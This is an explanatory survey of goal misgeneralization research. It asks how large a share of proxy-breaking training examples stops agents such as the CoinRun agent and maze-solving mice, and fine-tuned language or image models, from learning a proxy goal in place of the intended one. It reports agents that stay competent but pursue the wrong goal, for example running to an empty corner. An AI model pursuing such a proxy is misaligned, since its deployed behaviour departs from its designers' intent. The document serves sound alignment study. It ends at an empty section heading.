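# How many proxy-breaking training examples are needed to prevent learning the wrong goal

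## What is a proxy-breaking example, and how is its effect measured?

A mouse in a simple computer game searches a maze for cheese. Each round has a new maze, but throughout training the cheese is always in the same corner. The mouse starts by moving at random and eventually solves mazes it has never seen before. Then the researchers move the cheese. If the mouse learned to go to the cheese, it will find the new spot, but if it learned to go to the corner, it will run to the empty corner. The reward could not have favoured either goal, because the cheese was in that corner in every training maze.

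Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran this experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with the cheese in the upper right corner. Their mouse ran to the corner and ignored the cheese. An obvious remedy is to add proxy-breaking examples, which are training mazes where the cheese is somewhere else and running to the corner fails. The practical question is how many of these a training method needs before the mouse reliably goes for the cheese.

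The mouse learns by reinforcement learning. An agent receives a number called the reward when it does what the designer wants, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The learned rule by which the agent chooses its actions is called a policy. In these experiments, the policy is a neural network that takes in a picture or grid of the maze and outputs a move. Each generated maze, or generated instance of any such game, is called a level. Experiments with language models mostly use fine-tuning instead, in which researchers take a network that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on a smaller set of examples. A language model can also learn the wrong rule whenever two rules give the same answers on nearly all the examples.

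The intended goal is what the designer wants the model to pursue and what the reward or label scores (here, reaching the cheese). A proxy goal is a different goal that requires the same behaviour on most training data but different behaviour in some new situations (here, reaching the corner). In both terms, "goal" describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the mouse desires corners or that its network contains a representation of one.

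### A wrong goal, a missing skill and a wrong reward

Goal misgeneralization happens when a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. A policy can also fail by losing its competence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) shows both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. With its view flipped upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. With a new partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it skilfully followed the partner around every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. It scored much lower than an agent that did nothing or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

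The two founding papers distinguish a wrong goal from a missing skill slightly differently. Langosco and colleagues require only that the agent gets low reward while acting capably, as if it were optimizing some other reward. Shah and colleagues add that the model must also have been capable of the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would get it there much faster than learning from scratch. They call this definition provisional. The added condition matters for a mouse that has only ever seen cheese in a corner and cannot recognize it anywhere else. The mouse navigates well, so it has the wrong goal under the looser definition, but somebody would have to retrain it briefly to find out whether it meets the stricter one.

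Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test. It compares how probable the agent's path is under two explanations, an agent pursuing some reward function and a "device" following a fixed rule with no purpose. They computed both in a small grid world as negative log-probabilities, where a smaller number means a better explanation. A path that ran to the goal's old position scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device. A path that got stuck scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, so the device explanation was slightly better. They acknowledge that the calculation becomes intractable in larger environments, and in practice researchers use simpler behavioural checks.

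A wrongly specified reward is a different fault from goal misgeneralization. If the designers had mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, a mouse in the corner would earn full reward, and the reward would be at fault. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right, and the policy scores badly on it once the intended and learned goals require different behaviour. Scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward therefore distinguishes the two faults. This is easy in a maze but can be hard elsewhere. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on how to rob a grocery store. Perhaps it had wrongly extended "be informative" to harmful questions. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded that answer, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

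*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a general lemma that training in an environment ambiguous between two goals *may* lead to goal misgeneralization. Whether it does depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer one rule over another when the data fit both. For example, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) observed in *Learning from Failure* that image classification networks relied on a misleading correlation only when it was easier to learn than what the designers wanted them to learn.

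### Which mazes break the proxy?

Roughly, a maze is proxy-breaking when the cheese is somewhere other than the top left corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives exact definitions and a maze to apply them to. A mouse in a 13 × 13 grid earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the round ends when it does so or after 128 steps. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.999, so shorter paths score slightly higher. The proxy goal is a separate reward function that returns 1 the first time the mouse enters the top left corner. It plays no part in training and is used only to classify levels and measure behaviour.

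Write V(π, θ) for the score that policy π can expect on level θ under the intended goal, and P(π, θ) for its score under the proxy goal. A level θ is *non-distinguishing* if

argmax P(·, θ) ⊆ argmax V(·, θ).

An example is ambiguous if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so a mouse that pursues the corner perfectly does as well as possible at reaching the cheese. The definition doesn't require every policy that is best for the goal to be best for the proxy, because it only tests whether pursuing the proxy can hurt performance on the goal in that level.

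A level is *C-distinguishing*, for some number C ≥ 0, if at least one policy π is best for the proxy and yet

V(π, θ) < max V(·, θ) − C.

A level is a proxy-breaking example, or C-distinguishing, if at least one perfect proxy-follower scores more than C below the best possible score. Suppose the cheese lies 20 steps from the mouse, away from the corner. The best possible score is 0.999 to the power 19, about 0.98. A mouse that runs to the corner and stays there scores 0, so the level is C-distinguishing for every C below about 0.98. The words "at least one" matter because the imaginary proxy reward can be collected only once. A mouse that touches the corner and then goes to the cheese is therefore also a perfect proxy-follower, and it scores only slightly below the best. When C is 0, every level is either proxy-breaking or one where all perfect proxy-followers get the best possible score.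 When C is larger, some levels are neither, because following the proxy can lower the score there, but by no more than C.

The level generator places a wall in each cell with probability 25% and does not check that a path exists, so it sometimes walls in cheese placed in the middle of the maze. Such a level does not break the proxy or teach the policy anything, though at a glance it looks proxy-breaking. No policy can reach the cheese, so every policy scores 0, and running to the corner is as good as anything else. If the cheese is reachable but the corner is walled off, the level does count as distinguishing. No policy can earn the proxy reward there, so every policy is trivially optimal for the proxy, including one that avoids the cheese.

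Abdel Sadek and colleagues label maze levels by where the cheese is, regardless of whether the mouse can reach it. A nominal 1% of proxy-breaking levels is therefore slightly less than 1% in practice.

The third definition, a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, describes the move from training to deployment. It consists of two probabilities α and β with 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1, a constant C, and two distributions over levels. The training distribution puts probability α on C-distinguishing levels and the rest on non-distinguishing ones. The deployment distribution does the same with probability β. If one training maze in a hundred has reachable cheese outside the corner, and every maze after training does, then α is 0.01 and β is 1. The shift is dangerous when α is near 0 and β is near 1, because the designer sees almost no sign of trouble until the policy is in use.

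Langosco and colleagues require "low" reward without saying how low. The constant C also specifies this, as a distance below the best achievable score. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object to this general approach because falling short of the best score can be harmless. They would first compare the agent's performance with what happens if no agent is deployed. By that standard, the mouse in the corner does no damage, because it earns 0 and so would an empty maze, whereas the sphere-visiting agent is worse than no agent because it accumulates penalties. Maze experiments can show which goal training produced, but they provide little evidence of how bad the wrong goal would be in a setting with real consequences.

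### Mix, train, and test where the goals part

Nearly all the evidence on thresholds comes from one experimental design. The researchers build two sources of examples, one ambiguous and one proxy-breaking, and mix them:

training distribution = (1 − α) × ambiguous source + α × proxy-breaking source.

Researchers train a policy on a mixture in which a share α of the examples are proxy-breaking. They then stop training and test the policy only on cases where the intended goal and the proxy require different behaviour. They repeat this with other values of α. The threshold is the share above which training reliably yields the intended goal. It is specific to the task and training method, and there is no reason to expect the same value for a different task or method.

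Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained policies with α from 0.00001 to 0.1, plus the extremes 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested each policy on a batch of 256 proxy-breaking levels. At α = 0 the training levels contain no evidence against the proxy, so the test shows what the learner does by default. At α = 1 every training level is proxy-breaking, so the score is a realistic upper limit, which is below the theoretical maximum because some of the test mazes have no solution. The standard training method, domain randomization, draws levels at random from the fixed mixture. Some other methods choose levels by regret, the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the policy's own score, so for them α describes only the pool they start from.

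Langosco and colleagues used the same design earlier in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps from left to right past enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points. The coin normally sits at the far right end. They varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, and placed the coin randomly in every test level. Random placement in only 2% of training levels already helped a great deal.

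In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa to sort sentences into two classes. In one task, the intended rule was whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the proxy was whether the sentence contains the word "the". The original training sentences had both features or neither, so either rule fit them. The researchers then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of these sentences with ones that had only one of the two features, labelled by the intended rule. They tested the models only on sentences with one feature but not the other.

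The effect is measured only on cases where the goals differ, because an ordinary average would hide it. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) report results for a simple classifier on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which both the background and a nearby object tend to go with the type of car. The classifier got 81.18% right overall, but 38.71% in the group of pictures where it did worst.

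### What a low score does not prove

A mouse that fails to reach the moved cheese may be running to the corner or walking into a wall, so the policy has to pass some checks before its low score can be attributed to a wrong goal.

The trained policy should also still be competent on ambiguous cases. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues reported how often the agent died or got stuck on ordinary levels separately from how often it ran past a misplaced coin to the end. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found high scores on corner-cheese mazes at every α. They found one exception in another task, Keys and Chests, where the mouse must collect keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. Policies trained only on proxy-breaking levels, which have many keys and few chests, did badly on the ambiguous levels, where keys are scarce.

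Warstadt and colleagues first used unambiguous control tasks to check that each model could learn each feature at all. Their test sentences came from different templates than the training sentences, so they also tested the models on ambiguous sentences from the new templates. A model that fails on those has trouble with the templates, whichever rule it learned.

A policy that has learned the wrong goal should also score well on the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran their trained policies on proxy-breaking levels and scored them on reaching the corner. Where the intended score was low, the proxy score was high, as expected if the mouse was pursuing the wrong goal rather than failing to navigate. In Keys and Chests, they could not define a clean proxy reward, so they counted the keys the mouse was carrying. At most three chests were within reach on those levels, so a mouse with more than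 three keys was probably collecting more than it could use, which is reasonable but weaker evidence of a wrong goal.

Brown and Young (2026) use a cleaner method in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They put two objects in each test maze, run 100 rounds, and record how often the agent reaches each object first. They count rounds where it reaches neither within 200 steps separately, so incompetence isn't mistaken for a preference. They also tested whether agents can be said to have goals in unfamiliar mazes, by giving each object a single score per agent and using the scores to predict choices between held-out pairs. The scores picked the more frequently chosen object about 90% of the time, so the agents' choices were mostly consistent.

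A high proxy score doesn't show which proxy the agent learned. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to go to the wall at the end, and on ordinary levels both goals produce the same behaviour. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent continued through the wall in all 114 runs in which it got that far, which suggests that it had learned to move right.

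Finally, a CoinRun agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them by luck. Langosco and colleagues estimated how many by making the coin invisible. Shah and colleagues repeated this control and found that an agent trained with the coin always at the end earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin, so its successes were accidental. In the original experiment, however, even an agent trained with no proxy-breaking levels missed the coin somewhat less often than expected from the invisible-coin baseline, which hints that it was weakly drawn to the coin.

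Language tests of the kind Warstadt and colleagues use need less of this apparatus because they have only two possible labels, so the wrong answer is the proxy's answer. Their score is a correlation that runs from 1 (the model follows the intended rule) through 0 (it follows neither rule) to −1 (it follows the proxy). In a maze, an agent can go wrong in many ways, and a score of 0 does not show which one occurred.

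### The same thing under other names

Three research communities have studied this problem with little shared vocabulary. Image researchers use the terms "bias" and "debiasing". *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (2022) gives the standard example of a collection where most waterbirds appear against water. A waterbird on water is then a "bias-aligned" sample, and a waterbird on land is a "bias-conflicting" one. Mertia and colleagues call the proportion of bias-conflicting samples the bias-ratio, ρ, which is the same quantity as α. A lower ρ means a more biased dataset.

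| Common term | Reinforcement learning | Language | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | true goal, intended objective | linguistic generalization | class label |
| Proxy goal | proxy goal, proxy objective | surface generalization | bias or spurious attribute |
| Ambiguous example | non-distinguishing level | ambiguous data | bias-aligned sample |
| Proxy-breaking example | distinguishing level | disambiguating data; "inoculating" when added to training | bias-conflicting sample |
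| Share | α | percentage of inoculating data | bias-ratio ρ |
| Usual test | score on distinguishing levels | linguistic bias score, −1 to 1 | worst-group accuracy |

An α of one per cent can represent very different amounts of evidence in a set of pictures and a set of mazes. A picture of a waterbird on land has a label, so every training pass over it gives the network evidence against relying on water. A maze with the cheese out of the corner has no such label. The mouse learns from it only by comparing rounds that ended at the cheese with rounds that did not, and a mouse that already runs straight to the corner may seldom reach the cheese.

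## Why can training leave the wrong goal in place when some examples contradict it?

Suppose that 1% of the training mazes have the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always runs to the corner fails on those mazes but does as well as possible on the other 99%, so its average score is at most 0.01 below the best achievable. If training stops once the average is that good, it may produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a theorem based on this observation for training that maximizes average reward over a fixed mixture of levels, which is the aim of domain randomization.

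### How little the wrong goal costs

No practical training run finds the exact best policy, so the theorem assumes that training may end with any policy whose average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within a tolerance ε of the best. As before, α is the share of proxy-breaking levels in training, β is their share after deployment, and C is how far a perfect proxy-follower can fall short on each such level. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and scores more than βC below the best possible on the intended goal.

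The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy perfectly on both ambiguous and proxy-breaking levels, but on proxy-breaking levels it does so in a way that loses more than C. The definition of a proxy-breaking level guarantees that such a way exists. In the maze, the mouse runs to the corner and stays there. A single policy can do this because it sees the whole level and can behave differently on each one.

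The next step is to check that training would accept this policy. It loses nothing on ambiguous levels, by definition. On proxy-breaking levels it scores at least 0, and no policy can score more than 1. Therefore

shortfall in training ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α ≤ ε.

After deployment, the policy still loses nothing on ambiguous levels, but it loses more than C on a share β of levels. Its shortfall is therefore more than βC, which completes the proof.

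For example, let α and ε both be 0.01, and suppose a perfect cheese-seeker scores 0.98 on every maze. The corner-seeker averages 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702 in training, which is 0.0098 below the cheese-seeker and within the tolerance. If every maze after training has the cheese outside the corner, the corner-seeker scores 0 and its shortfall is 0.98, which is 100 times its shortfall in training.

ε is whatever gap remains between the achieved score and the best achievable score when training ends, so a designer doesn't choose it. The designer usually doesn't know how large it is either, because the best achievable score is unknown. Ordinary testing doesn't help much. In 256 mazes drawn from this training mixture, a designer would expect only two or three failures and could easily blame them on difficult mazes.

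The condition α ≤ ε is sufficient but not necessary. If the proxy-breaking mazes had so many walls that even the best mouse averaged only 0.5 on them, the corner-seeker would lose half as much and could stay within the tolerance with α as high as 2ε. A policy that loses more than C on every proxy-breaking level has a shortfall above αC, so it can't stay within a tolerance smaller than that. But a policy that seeks the cheese in nine-tenths of those mazes and the corner in the rest loses only about a tenth as much as the corner-seeker. As α rises, policies within the tolerance can fail on a smaller share of the proxy-breaking levels, so from the arithmetic alone, we would expect gradual improvement rather than a sudden switch.

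The theorem also shows only that training *could* end with the wrong goal. A mouse that always seeks the cheese has a shortfall of zero, so it is within the tolerance too. And the theorem applies to any proxy that fits the definitions, including absurd ones that nobody expects a network to learn, such as "go to the cheese unless the maze has exactly 40 walls, in which case go to the corner". Abdel Sadek and colleagues say explicitly that they don't model inductive bias (and they prove a contrasting guarantee for training that minimizes worst-case regret). To predict which of the acceptable policies a network will learn, we have to look at how it learns.

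### The simpler rule gets a head start

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied this with artificial data, which let them control the difficulty of each rule. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. In one experiment, the correct label is the product of ten particular entries, so it depends on whether the number of −1s among them is even or odd. This rule is hard to learn because changing any one of the ten flips the label, so a network gains nothing by tracking only nine. The proxy is the product of four other entries, and it matches the label on most examples. The remaining entries are noise. The researchers trained a small network with 100 hidden neurons on a continuous supply of new examples.

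The network learned the four-entry rule first. Training adjusts each weight using its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would change the error. At the start, the gradient is proportional to ½ − α for the proxy's entries and to ½ for the intended rule's entries. With α at 1%, these factors are 0.49 and 0.50, so the imperfect correlation barely reduces the proxy's gradient. But each gradient also has a second factor, which shrinks rapidly as the number of entries in the rule grows. The four-entry rule therefore has a much larger gradient, and its advantage grows exponentially with the difference in length between the two rules.

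Once the network has learned the proxy, it learns the intended rule more slowly. The best a network can do with the proxy alone is to give the proxy's answer with confidence 1 − α. An example then changes the weights in proportion to the error that remains on it. Ambiguous examples make up a share 1 − α of the data and have a remaining error of α. Proxy-breaking examples make up a share α and have a remaining error of 1 − α. Each group contributes α(1 − α), for a total of 2α(1 − α). If the proxy were uncorrelated with the label, the total would be ½. The gradient for the intended rule is therefore smaller by a factor of

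2α(1 − α) ÷ ½ = 4α(1 − α).

| Share of proxy-breaking examples (α) | Gradient for the intended rule, relative to no correlation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.36 |
| 5% | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 |

When 1% of training examples break the proxy, the network initially learns the intended rule at about a twenty-fifth of the normal speed. Each proxy-breaking example has a large effect, but more than half of batches of 64 contain none. The other examples have almost no effect because the network already gets them right.

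The formula declines smoothly, but Qiu and colleagues found that the time needed to learn the intended rule hardly changed until α fell to about 20%, then increased sharply. They suggest this happens because the proxy's initial gradient exceeds that of the intended rule only when the correlation is strong enough, and because a strong correlation also makes it harder for training to undo what the network has learned about the proxy. Even with α at 1%, the network eventually learned the intended rule perfectly.

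*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) measured a similar delay in an easier problem. Each input contained one of 50 symbols, which determined the label, and a two-valued cue that matched the label only some of the time. A single-layer network needed 306 training steps on average to become fully correct when the cue was wrong half the time and therefore useless. It needed 1,420 steps when the cue was wrong 25% of the time, 2,664 at 10% and 3,680 at 4%. Before becoming fully correct, the networks tended to get stuck at the accuracy they could reach using the cue alone.

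The delay also depends on the network. In Chiang's experiment, replacing a useless cue with one that was wrong 4% of the time made the single-layer network twelve times slower, but a three-layer network less than three times slower. Earlier training can also shorten the delay. With 500 symbols and a cue that was wrong 4% of the time, a two-layer network needed 1,953 steps from scratch, but 857 if Chiang first trained it to predict the cue from the symbol. Qiu and colleagues found that image networks already trained on a large collection of photographs were much less sensitive to proxies than networks starting from random weights. A rule that is hard for an untrained network to learn may be easy for one that has already learned the relevant features, so the same α can affect the two differently.

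Networks don't always learn the simpler rule first, however. When Qiu and colleagues tested "staircase" rules, in which learning the first few entries makes the next ones easier, their network learned the proxy and the intended rule at the same time, to differing degrees. Even proxies almost as complex as the intended rule slowed the learning of that rule. When the correlation was strong, the neurons that had learned the proxy kept their weights after the network had learned the intended rule, so the proxy could still influence the network's answers.

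All these networks received a correct label for every example, but the mouse does not. If a corner-seeking mouse stumbles on the cheese in 5% of proxy-breaking mazes, and those mazes are 1% of training, it is rewarded for reaching cheese outside the corner in only one round in 2,000. The supervised formula therefore probably understates the delay in reinforcement learning, though nobody has derived the corresponding factor for the maze.

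### How strong must the proxy be?

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive an explicit condition for the proxy to dominate early in training. They give each feature a strength, which describes how readily the network learns from it. Call the proxy's strength s and the intended feature's strength c. They use α for the majority share, the fraction of examples on which the proxy is right. With α kept as the proxy-breaking share, their majority share becomes 1 − α, and the condition is

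s(1 − 2α) > c.

The factor 1 − 2α comes from counting examples. At the start of training, the network favors neither label on average, so every example affects it equally strongly. Ambiguous examples increase its reliance on the proxy and proxy-breaking ones reduce it, which leaves a net effect of (1 − α) − α = 1 − 2α. Every example increases its reliance on the intended feature, because that feature always matches the label. The network therefore begins to learn the proxy at speed s(1 − 2α)/2 and the intended feature at speed c/2.

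Suppose the proxy is twice as strong as the intended feature, with s = 2 and c = 1. At α = 1%, the speeds are 0.98 for the proxy and 0.5 for the intended feature. On an ambiguous example, the speeds add up, and the network's output moves towards the right answer at a speed of 1.48. On a proxy-breaking example, they oppose each other, and the output moves towards the wrong answer at a speed of 0.48. The network therefore becomes less accurate than a coin flip on proxy-breaking examples. At α = 30%, the proxy's speed falls to 0.4, below the intended feature's 0.5, so the output moves in the right direction on both kinds of example.

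Solving the condition for α gives

α < ½(1 − c/s).

If the proxy is twice as strong as the intended feature (s = 2c), it leads whenever fewer than 25% of examples break it. That threshold rises to 45% if the proxy is ten times as strong, and falls to about 4.5% if it is only 10% stronger and about 1% if it is 2% stronger. A proxy that is no stronger than the intended feature never leads as long as some examples contradict it. Modest differences in relative strength can therefore change the critical share a lot, which is one plausible reason different tasks need such different shares of proxy-breaking examples.

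This condition only describes the beginning of training, though, and can't be used to predict which rule the network will end up with. Fazla and Hashemi prove that the early pattern lasts for some period, but they don't say how long. Their analysis also assumes an idealized, infinitely wide network that handles the two features in separate parts. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the network relied more on the simpler rule early in training but still ended up with the intended one.

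The early pattern does appear in ordinary networks. Fazla and Hashemi trained a standard image network on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background is the proxy. They then tested it on pictures of landbirds on land, with the bird and the background separated. The network's response to the background settled much faster than its response to the bird. But there is no obvious way to measure s and c in advance for a new task, so the condition is more useful for explaining a threshold than for predicting one.

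### Memorizing the exceptions

A network trained on a fixed dataset can also reach a perfect training score by using the proxy for most examples and memorizing the answers to the few that contradict it.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found evidence of this in networks with more than enough capacity to fit their training data. One task was to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Gender was the proxy, because few of the blond people in the data were men. The researchers weighted the examples so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally in training. The smallest network got 12.4% of its worst group wrong in training and 25.6% wrong on new pictures. The largest networks made no training errors but got more than 60% of their worst group wrong on new pictures.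 On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model large enough to fit all the training data did better than 42.4%.

The large networks could have learned the intended feature and memorized the examples it failed to explain. Sagawa and colleagues propose that such networks tend towards the solution that requires the least memorization. One of their simulations had 3,000 training examples, of which 10% broke the proxy, so a model that relies on the proxy has to memorize 300. The intended feature was noisy, and at the noise level they chose, even the best use of it alone gives the wrong answer about 16% of the time. A model that relies on it would have to memorize roughly 480 examples, which is more than the proxy requires. If half the examples broke the proxy, relying on it would mean memorizing 1,500. In the simulation, large models stopped doing worse than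 small ones when half the examples broke the proxy.

They also proved a version of this for a simple linear model with many extra noise inputs, which it can use to memorize individual examples. Training tends towards the smallest weights that fit the data as a set, and each memorized example makes the weights larger. The squared size of the weights needs to grow only with the number of proxy-breaking examples if the model uses the proxy, but it grows with the size of the whole dataset if the model uses the noisy intended feature. When at most one example in 2,001 breaks the proxy, and the noise levels meet certain conditions, the model with the extra inputs gets at least two-thirds of the examples wrong in the group it does worst on. Without those inputs, the worst-group error can be below a quarter on similar data.

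This explains why giving the rare examples extra weight did little for large networks. Once a model has memorized an example, counting it more heavily doesn't make the proxy less useful on the other examples. Deleting common examples worked better. When Sagawa and colleagues cut the celebrity photographs to 3.4% of the original number, with groups of equal size, a large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1%. In the smaller dataset, a network that relied on hair colour had far fewer examples left to memorize.

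The argument depends on the intended feature being noisy. In the maze, the position of the cheese is exact, so a mouse that goes to the cheese has no exceptions to memorize, and by this argument training should favor the intended goal. But training on a fixed dataset can still leave the wrong goal in place if the intended rule is hard to learn, even when that rule is exact. When Qiu and colleagues trained networks on 20,000 fixed examples, many learned the ten-entry rule only weakly, and the result depended heavily on their random starting weights.

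Memorization is much less useful to an agent that keeps seeing new levels. When training with domain randomization, Abdel Sadek and colleagues generate a new batch of mazes for each round. Walls are placed at random across 169 cells, so even the most likely layout, an empty grid, has less than a one in 10²⁰ chance of appearing. A mouse that memorized the route to the cheese in one maze would almost certainly never use it again. To improve its score on future proxy-breaking mazes, it has to learn something that applies to many of them.

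The agent could still learn the proxy with an exception added. For example, a mouse might learn to take the cheese when it lies close to the route to the corner and to ignore it otherwise. This rule works in mazes the mouse has never seen, so a constant supply of new mazes doesn't prevent the mouse from learning it. New mazes do ensure that every remaining failure continues to reduce the reward, however long training goes on.

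### Would longer training solve the problem?

With new levels, a reliable reward and at least some proxy-breaking examples, training to the best possible average score would in principle prevent the wrong goal from causing failures. Failing on any level that training can produce would lower the average, so a policy with the best average must do as well as possible on all of them. But training would have to get very close to that best score. Suppose each failure lowers a level's score by 0.9 and the designer will accept failures on 5% of proxy-breaking levels. If the share of proxy-breaking levels, α, is 1%, the average score must be within 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.00045 of the best. At α = 0.001%, it must be within 0.00000045. If α is zero, a policy with the wrong goal can still get a perfect average score.

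Training longer was enough in Chiang's toy problem and in Qiu and colleagues' experiments with new examples. It may not be enough for the mouse, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues found only a slight benefit from substantially longer training in one of their mazes, possibly because a mouse that has become very good at reaching the corner wanders less, so extra training produces few of the experiences that could correct its goal.

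With a fixed dataset, longer training may not help even in principle. Sagawa and colleagues' large networks already had zero error on their training examples, so they could not improve by that measure. The ε in the theorem is the gap on the whole distribution of levels. A network can have no gap on a sample of examples and still have a large gap on the distribution they came from.

The model with the best ordinary test score can rely on the proxy more than a model with a worse score. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove this for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If the proxy and the intended feature are imperfectly correlated, a model fitted with enough data and no restriction on its weights doesn't rely on the proxy on average. Researchers often penalize large weights to make the model less sensitive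 to noise and improve its predictions, but the penalty also shifts some weight onto the proxy. Bombari and Mondelli show that the penalty with the lowest test error falls in a range where the model relies on the proxy, and does so more as the penalty increases. A designer who tunes such a model for the best score on data like the training data will therefore choose one that partly relies on the proxy.

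## How large a share was needed in CoinRun and in maze tasks?

In CoinRun, agents ran past far fewer coins once 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In two of three maze tasks, the mouse kept pursuing the proxy until the proxy and the goal differed in about 10% of the training mazes. In the third, about 1% was enough. The reward was correct in every case, and the agents had similar networks and learned with the same algorithm.

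### Two per cent in CoinRun

CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a collection of simple video games with procedurally generated levels. The agent sees the screen as an image, and the round ends when it reaches the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, for 200 million steps on a set of 100,000 levels. A share of 2% therefore meant about 2,000 levels with a randomly placed coin, and the agent could return to each many times.

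The researchers trained a series of agents with different shares of proxy-breaking examples and plotted how often each one missed the coin and went to the end of the level. This happened less often as the share rose, and they call the effect of 2% a great improvement. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an earlier version of the experiment. A reader there called adamShimi took its graph to show that 2% cut how often agents failed this way to a third.

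So the new agent still ran past a third as many coins as an agent trained without random coins would have. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later wrote that 2% "prevents goal misgeneralization" in CoinRun, which overstates the result. They also pointed out that Langosco and colleagues tried no share between 0 and 2%. The improvement might begin at 1% or at 0.01%, but eliminating the failures takes more than 2%.

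Agents trained without random coins did only somewhat better than if the coin had been invisible, so luck can't explain the improvement. PPO also trains a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. When the coin had always been at the end of the level, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end than elsewhere, but whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to the estimates across 950 images. An agent that misses only a third as many coins has therefore learned something about coins that the original agent mostly hadn't.

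The size of the improvement is less certain. adamShimi also noticed in the earlier graph that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins rose. adamShimi suggested that these agents may have learned that they should do something more complicated than going right but aren't competent enough to do it. Agents that make detours may also meet more enemies. An agent that dies before the end of the level doesn't count as having run past the coin, so some of the fall in goal failures could come from extra deaths.

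### Three mazes, two thresholds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried shares of proxy-breaking examples as small as 0.001%. They built three tasks in the same 13 × 13 grid and trained simulated mice in them with PPO and domain randomization.

| Task | Ambiguous mazes | Proxy-breaking mazes | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | cheese in the top left corner | cheese in a random place | go to the corner | about 10% |
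| Cheese on a Dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish in separate places | go to the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | collect keys | about 10% |

In Cheese on a Dish, the dish can be anywhere in the maze. Only the cheese earns a reward, but the round ends as soon as the mouse reaches either object, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish scores 0. In Keys and Chests, opening a chest uses up one key.

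Mice trained for 200 million steps in the two cheese tasks and 400 million in Keys and Chests. In each training round, the mouse spent 128 steps in each of 256 new mazes, so 200 million steps covered about 1.6 million mazes. About 16 of those broke the proxy at a share of 0.001%, and about 16,000 did at 1%. In Cheese in the Corner, even 1% wasn't enough to prevent the mouse from learning the wrong goal. The researchers averaged the scores in that task over eight random seeds.

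These thresholds are approximate. Two of them are 10%, the largest share the researchers tried below 100%, so a share of 20% or 30% might improve the results further.

In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut off the cheese in about 7% of the proxy-breaking mazes and about 18% of the ambiguous ones, where two walls are enough to seal off the corner. Leaving out the unsolvable mazes raises a nominal share of 10% to about 11%, a small change compared with the tenfold difference between the two cheese tasks.

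Below the thresholds, the mice scored well on the proxy, so they were competent but had the wrong goal. This is especially clear in Cheese on a Dish, because a mouse can reach only one of the two objects in a round.

In both cheese tasks, pursuing the proxy lowers the average score by at most α, yet at a share of 1%, training produced the proxy goal in one task and not in the other. The size of the loss therefore doesn't easily explain the difference. The rules should even favour Cheese in the Corner, where a mouse that reaches the empty corner can use its remaining steps to wander and perhaps find the cheese. Since the tasks share a grid size, learning algorithm and number of steps, the most likely explanation is that the intended goal is harder to learn, relative to its proxy, in one task than in the other.

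The size of the penalty for following the proxy may matter more in Keys and Chests. In both kinds of maze, the mouse can open at most three chests, and collecting unnecessary keys mainly delays it. A 40-step detour before the first chest lowers the reward for that chest by only about 4%. The loss becomes serious when the mouse runs out of time and leaves chests unopened. In many of this task's proxy-breaking mazes, then, following the proxy probably loses the mouse little reward, so a larger share of these mazes is needed to make the same difference to the average score.

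### One dish, six channels

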